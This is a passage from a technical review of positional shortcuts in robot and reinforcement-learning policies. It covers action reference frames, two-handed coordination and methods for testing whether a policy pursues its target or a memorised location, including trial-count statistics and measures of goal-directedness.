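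The researchers compared a policy that expressed its actions in the robot's fixed frame, with the camera's pose as an extra input, to one that expressed its actions in the camera's frame. With the camera frame, success rose from 1 to 6 of 10 attempts at picking up a mug by its handle, and from 0 to 4 of 10 at hammering a nail. The samples are small, but there is a plausible explanation. If the handle is 40 cm in front of the camera, the hand's target is also 40 cm in front of it, wherever the camera is. In the robot's frame, the policy has to combine what it sees with the camera's pose to find the same target.

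This frame introduced a new shortcut. If the observer takes exactly the same position relative to the mug in every demonstration, the handle is always in the same place in the camera's frame. A single fixed path then fits all the demonstrations, and the policy can reproduce it without using the image. Wang and colleagues warn that policies may ignore the image entirely when paths relative to the camera are too similar, although they give no measurements of this. A fixed path fails whenever the observer has to choose another viewpoint, for instance because something blocks its usual one.

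In LIBERO, the soup was always at nearly the same displacement from the gripper, which allowed a similar shortcut. Moving the mug around the room doesn't help if the camera moves with it, so the demonstrations have to vary the mug's position relative to the camera.

### Two hands without a common reference

With two hands, measuring each movement from the hand that makes it can lose the relation between them. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, found this on a wheeled humanoid robot that learns household tasks from people wearing a headset and sensor-equipped grippers. The policy receives images from one head camera and two wrist cameras, but no readings of the robot's joints. It outputs a series of target poses for the head and both grippers, in one of three frames:

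- Relative-pure measures each target from that part's own pose at the start of the series.
- Relative-head measures all the targets from the head's starting pose.
- Relative-base measures all the targets from a point on the floor directly below the head, with "forward" set by the direction the head faces.

The table gives average progress through each task over 20 attempts, with partial credit for completed steps.

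| Task | Relative-base | Relative-pure | Relative-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a toy in a basket | 75.0% | 85.0% | 20.0% |
| Tidying two sofa pillows | 95.0% | 47.9% | 25.0% |
| Throwing away a cup | 76.0% | 69.0% | 32.0% |
| Average | 82.0% | 67.3% | 25.7% |

Relative-base did better than relative-pure on average only because of the pillow task, which needs both hands. In the other two tasks combined, relative-pure did slightly better.

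The reason can be seen by following the gap between the hands. Let g be the left hand's position minus the right hand's. In the relative-pure frame, the policy outputs a movement for each hand, Δl and Δr, so the new gap is

g + Δl − Δr.

If the hands start 2 cm too far apart, that error remains unless the policy detects it in its images and corrects it. In a shared frame, the policy outputs two target positions, l* and r*, so the new gap is l* − r* regardless of the old gap. The researchers observed drift and poor coordination between the hands with relative-pure actions on longer tasks.

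Relative-head also has a shared frame, but that frame moves with the head. If the head sinks by 5 cm, the same output sends both hands 5 cm too low. Tao and colleagues often saw such vertical drift lead to failure. Relative-base avoids this by measuring height from the floor, while still leaving out where in the room the robot stands. Measuring from the floor could cause problems with furniture of a new height, as it did for the pen-picking robot, but these tasks weren't designed to test this.

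On three other tasks, with demonstrations recorded by steering the robot itself, absolute joint angles reached 86.3 percent and relative-base actions 78.7 percent. This is limited evidence for the world frame, because a mobile robot's joint angles describe its arms relative to its own body, not to the room. They specify the positions of both hands relative to that body, so they too give the hands a common reference.

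### When absolute position belongs in the task

A policy needs to know its location if two places give it the same agent-centred observation but require different actions. Fixed hazards that the policy can't see are the plainest case. In the earlier empty 10 by 10 grid, the observation "target three cells to the right" occurs in 70 arrangements, and a policy without memory that receives only the displacement must treat them all alike. If there is an invisible pit near the middle of the grid, then whichever of the four moves the policy chooses, one of those arrangements has the pit in the next cell. Giving the policy the agent's coordinates would solve this, and so would adding the pit to the list of objects, with its displacement from the agent. Chang and colleagues' agents, whose networks treated all directions alike, had the same difficulty with obstacles missing from their input.

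A pedestrian without a wall sensor can also use its coordinates to avoid walls, as long as the walls stay where they were in training. If the walls might move, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest one is safer.

Location is also useful when landmarks and rewards lie beyond the agent's view. Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022), in *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, studied the collection of coins in a virtual field 160 metres across. Coins are visible only within 8 metres, and 225 of the 325 lie in four clusters. The researchers trained agents to imitate 50 recorded human runs, one at a time, and then improved them with reinforcement learning. Agents given both their position and the direction of the nearest visible coin did better than agents given only their position in all 50 comparisons. Agents given only the coin's direction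 also did worse than those given both, because they had no memory and received the same input wherever no coin was visible.

Knowing where the clusters are is useful only while they stay in place. Giammarino and colleagues moved the clusters and trained the agents for another 2 million steps, a fifth of the original amount. After that, 46 of the 50 agents with both inputs could collect more than 80 percent of the coins. The researchers attribute this to the coin cue, which works wherever the clusters are.

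Coordination requires a shared reference frame, though it need not be fixed to the room. A robot's two hands can use the robot's own base. Separate agents that have to divide an area or report what they find need a frame they all know, because "two metres ahead" is a different place for each of them. When one agent has to judge what another can see, it may do better to measure positions from the other agent than to use a map or its own view.

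In many of these cases, the policy needs only part of its absolute position. The humanoid's frame keeps its height above the floor but discards its location in the room. The convenience-store robot's episode-relative encoding is a similar compromise.

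## How to test a policy for positional shortcuts

To find a positional shortcut, a tester has to change one feature of the scene or the input after training, so that the coincidence the shortcut relies on no longer holds, and record what the policy does.

### Predicting the result of each change

Suppose an agent moves north, south, east or west on a large open floor. In training it always starts at column 10, row 10, and the target is always six cells to the east, at column 16, row 10. The agent receives both positions in the world frame, and an episode ends when it reaches the target. Four policies would all take the same six steps:

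- The target seeker compares the two positions and closes the gap.
- The location proxy goes to column 16, row 10, and stays there.
- The direction proxy keeps going east.
- The replayed sequence takes six steps east and stops, whatever the agent observes. This requires memory or a timer.

The table shows where each policy takes the agent after a change.

| Change | Target seeker | Location proxy | Direction proxy | Replayed sequence |
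|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, with the agent, moves 3 cells east | reaches target | stops 3 cells short | reaches target | reaches target |
| Only the target moves, 3 cells north | reaches target | stops at old cell | runs past old cell | stops at old cell |
| Only the start moves, 3 cells north | reaches target | reaches target | runs east, missing target | stops 3 cells north of target |
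| Scene makes a quarter turn about the start | reaches target | stops at old cell | runs past old cell | stops at old cell |
| Target disappears | no clear prediction | stops at old cell | runs past old cell | stops at old cell |
| Agent's own column reads 3 too high | stops 3 cells short | stops 3 cells short | reaches target | reaches target |
| Target's column reads 3 too low | stops 3 cells short | reaches target | reaches target | reaches target |

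Shifting the whole scene preserves all the distances within it, so a failure must come from the policy's use of absolute position. Moving only the target shows whether the policy follows it, but can't distinguish the location proxy from the replayed sequence, because both end at the old cell. Moving only the start does distinguish them, because the replayed sequence then misses the target. This test is weak on its own, though, because the location proxy and the target seeker both pass it.

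Rotating the scene by a quarter turn exposes rules based on compass directions. Mirroring the scene does the same in a side-view game, where rotation would also turn gravity. If the agent's actions are "forward" and "turn left" and its heading rotates with the scene, a replayed action sequence still reaches the target, so the tester has to rotate everything except the agent.

When the target is removed, a policy that relies on a positional shortcut acts as before, while one that seeks the target might search, stop or go to something else. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, found that its policy often grasped some object even when the instruction named one that wasn't there. A grasp is therefore evidence that the policy relies on a remembered position only if the arm goes to the target's old position instead of to another visible object.

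In the last two rows, one input changes while the world stays the same, as in the edit to the pen-picking robot's height reading. Success in these tests can be a bad sign, because it may mean the policy ignores the changed input. When the target's column reads 3 too low, the target seeker stops short, but the other three policies still reach the target.

A tester can also change an input without moving the robot. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) recalculates a policy's actions at recorded moments under a different instruction and never executes them. Only the instruction differs, but the comparison covers just the next few movements, not where the arm would end up.

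Some edits to a policy's input are too drastic to reveal a positional shortcut. *DeRail* (2026) altered the instruction and the camera input separately for five robot policies. The arms often still carried out recognizable tasks when the instruction was altered, but tended to drift or move erratically when the camera input was. Drifting shows that a policy needs its images, but not whether it uses them to find the target or to recognize a familiar layout.

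### Scoring

The direction proxy and the replayed sequence succeed and fail after the same changes, so success rates alone can't distinguish them. The tester also has to record where the agent goes, which differs between the two.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) used two of these tests on a robot policy that puts a named fruit on a plate. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the arm still reached for the original fruit in all 10 trials. When the instruction stayed the same but the fruit swapped places with another object, the arm grasped the fruit in 3 of 18 trials and went to the fruit's old position in the other 15. As with the LIBERO models, the swap alone doesn't show which cue the policy followed, but the renaming test suggests it was the scene.

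*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. It ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, then fitted a single preference score for each object. These scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the pairs not used for fitting. A tester could check for a location proxy in the same way, by recording whether the agent first reaches the target, the target's old location or neither.

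Some successes are accidental. Suppose a policy that can't see the target still reaches it in a fraction b of trials, which a tester can measure by making the target invisible, as in CoinRun. If the policy seeks the target successfully in a fraction f of trials and ignores it in the rest, its success rate is

s = f + (1 − f)b, so f = (s − b)/(1 − b).

With s = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the policy seeks the target in only 20 percent of trials. When Zhang and colleagues excluded correct reaches that might have been accidental from their swap test, π₀.₅'s count fell from 42 to 29 in 200 episodes.

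The direction of a change can also make a policy cross the target by accident. If the scene in the example moved west instead of east, the location proxy would cross the target on its way to column 16.

The changed task must still be solvable. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training a separate agent on each altered version of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The agent trained with random starting places earned 90 percent of the baseline reward, so those starts don't make the game much harder. But the agent trained with some enemies removed earned only 14 percent, although fewer enemies should make the game easier. That training run probably went wrong, so its result is a poor benchmark.

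With robots, a tester can simplify the instruction while keeping the scene and the required movement the same. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested three policies on instructions such as "place the third object from the left in the bowl", using combinations of objects and spatial terms absent from the spatial instructions in training. The policies succeeded in 41 to 52 percent of trials. In a matched subset of the scenes, direct instructions that needed no spatial reasoning raised success by 28 to 40 percentage points, to between 82 and 89 percent. Many of the failures therefore occurred because the policies misinterpreted the instruction, not because they couldn't make the movement.

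The size of the change matters too. A location proxy fails once the target moves beyond the gripper's margin of error. A target seeker should keep succeeding until the target is out of reach or out of view. A gradual decline, like that of π₀.₅, suggests a mixture of the two. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues limit the size of each change to keep the tasks coherent and feasible. By varying the limit, they can measure how sensitive a policy is to larger changes.

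### How many trials are enough?

Robot trials are slow, so many experiments run only 10 to 30 per condition. If a policy's true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

The pen-picking robot succeeded in 0 of 30 trials at each new table height, but the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true success rate is still nearly 10 percent. With no successes in n trials, this limit is roughly 3/n.

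| Trials, all failures | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The same limits apply to the failure rate when every trial succeeds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower limit of 83.2 percent on the success rate for 20 successes in 20 trials. It uses a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5 percent for error at each end and is therefore slightly wider than a one-sided interval.

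Results near 50 percent are less certain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty there at about 30 points either way with 10 trials and 10 points with 100. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 percent takes about 356 trials per policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares a policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials with one that succeeded in 11 of 17, and finds an 11 percent probability that the second is actually better. Large effects take far fewer trials to detect. The pen-picking robot went from 0 successes in 30 trials to 30 in 30 after the height edit, which can't plausibly be chance.

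Graded scores also reduce the number of trials needed. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), establishing a difference takes 80 trials when each is scored as a success or failure, but only 18 with a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops tests that use graded scores and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. One graded score for positional shortcuts is the distance the hand's end point shifts when the target is moved, divided by the distance the target moved. A target seeker scores 1 and a location proxy scores 0.

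These calculations assume that trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Ten trials at each of three new positions don't count as 30 independent tests of new positions, because they sample only three. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that when testing on new objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of trials. If a policy works at three randomly chosen positions, the share of all positions where it works could still be as low as 0.05^(1/3), or 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

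### Is the agent pursuing a goal?

Langosco and colleagues used a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure by calculation. The method describes a system either as an agent, by the function it optimizes, or as a device, by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well.

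For an observed path τ, the method adds up how well each candidate explains it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), over possible rules d

Here η is the prior probability of each candidate. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if its reward is low in the new setting and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

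The test used a 20 by 20 grid in which every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal priors. A device chose its move based on the kind of cell in front of it. Both the goal-directed candidates and the devices could make random errors.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the fixed training goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old goal after it has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
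| Gets lost from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the lost path, the rounded values give 1/(1 + e^(72−69)), or about 0.05, close to the published figure. The probability is the same whether the path goes to the old goal or the right one, so the tester still needs the reward, or the most probable goal on the list, to tell these apart. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths with simple rules that imitated each kind of behaviour, so the experiment checks the definition but not how well it works on trained policies.

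The method can also misclassify a direction proxy. Suppose a policy walks 19 steps east across an open 20 by 20 grid. "Go east when the way is clear" is one of four possible rules for open floor, while the square at the end of the row is one of about 400 possible goals. The other factors are roughly equal, so the probability that the policy is an agent is at most a few percent. The method would classify it as a device, and its failure wouldn't meet the formal definition of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a device would need a much more complicated rule to jump over obstacles, which would favour the "agent" explanation.

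But the calculation isn't practical for a game like CoinRun. The method has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate goal. It also has to sum over deterministic devices, and even the small grid world of Orseau and colleagues, with 24 situations and four moves, has 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) of them. That sum is manageable only because it has a simple formula. A game seen through screen images has vastly more situations than the grid world. Langosco and colleagues add that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

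MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare each goal with random choice instead of a set of devices. Their score is the average of

log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k),

where k is the number of available actions and π_β is a model that favours actions serving the goal. The parameter β, which sets how strongly it favours them, takes the value that best predicts the observed behaviour. In their example, cheese is on a mouse's left or right with equal probability. A mouse that goes towards it 80 percent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69.

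If the cheese is always on the right in training, a mouse that always goes right also scores 0.69 for pursuing cheese. If the cheese is then on the left half the time, that mouse's score falls to 0. Testers therefore still need to move the target when they use the formula. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score from one distribution of situations can't separate true goals from spurious ones, and that the calculation may be intractable in complex settings.

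### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

Conclusions drawn from saliency maps often go untested, although the maps look like a quicker way to find out what a policy uses. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested similar claims by editing the games. In Breakout, a saliency map highlighted the gap an agent had made in the bricks, which suggested that the agent aimed at gaps. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, whether the map highlighted the gap depended on where the gap was in the picture.

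In Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed, and the two changes were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). Attention maps have a similar weakness. When an object was moved, π₀.₅'s attention followed it, but the arm usually went to the object's old position.

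Saliency methods typically blur or mask pixels, which creates pictures that the game never produces. Editing the game avoids this problem, but an edit can change more than the tester intends. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of teleporting the agent, which changes both its location and its distance from everything else. Shifting the whole scene is a cleaner test of location because it keeps those distances the same.

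Witty and colleagues recommend changing one component of the game at a time. They also put agents in unfamiliar situations without editing the game, for example by making them take 10 or 20 random moves or letting a person play the opening. These methods are easier but change several things at once. When Witty and colleagues edited only the starting position, their ordinary agent mostly stood still, and its games often ended before it had covered one section of track. This behaviour matches none of the proxies in the prediction table and looks like a capability failure.

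A newer method changes the policy instead of the scene. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) add small random changes to a robot model's weights, measure how much the next actions from the original and four altered copies differ, and use that difference as a warning score for failure. They tested this on π₀.₅ with LIBERO-PRO's moved objects. The probability that a failed run scored higher than a successful one was 0.96 for the Spatial suite, 0.89 for Goal and only 0.64 for Object, where guessing would give 0.5. If a model has firmly memorized an object's old position, every copy may make nearly the same wrong movement, so agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut.

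### What a passed test leaves open

A policy that follows a landmark, such as a red mark beside a drawer, can pass the test if the tester moves the landmark along with the target. Moving the target alone would expose this shortcut.

A policy that tends to stay still can also pass tests in which the correct response is to do nothing, even if it doesn't understand the instruction. *Spa-Bench* includes such tests, and the three policies in it failed every counting trial with an unfamiliar combination, almost always because the arm didn't act.

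A pass applies only to the trained policy tested and the range of changes in the test. Another training run may produce a different rule, and a policy that succeeds when the target is moved 10 cm may go to the target's original position when the target is moved 30 cm. If the tester moves the target but always starts the robot from the same pose, the result doesn't show whether the policy depends on that pose.
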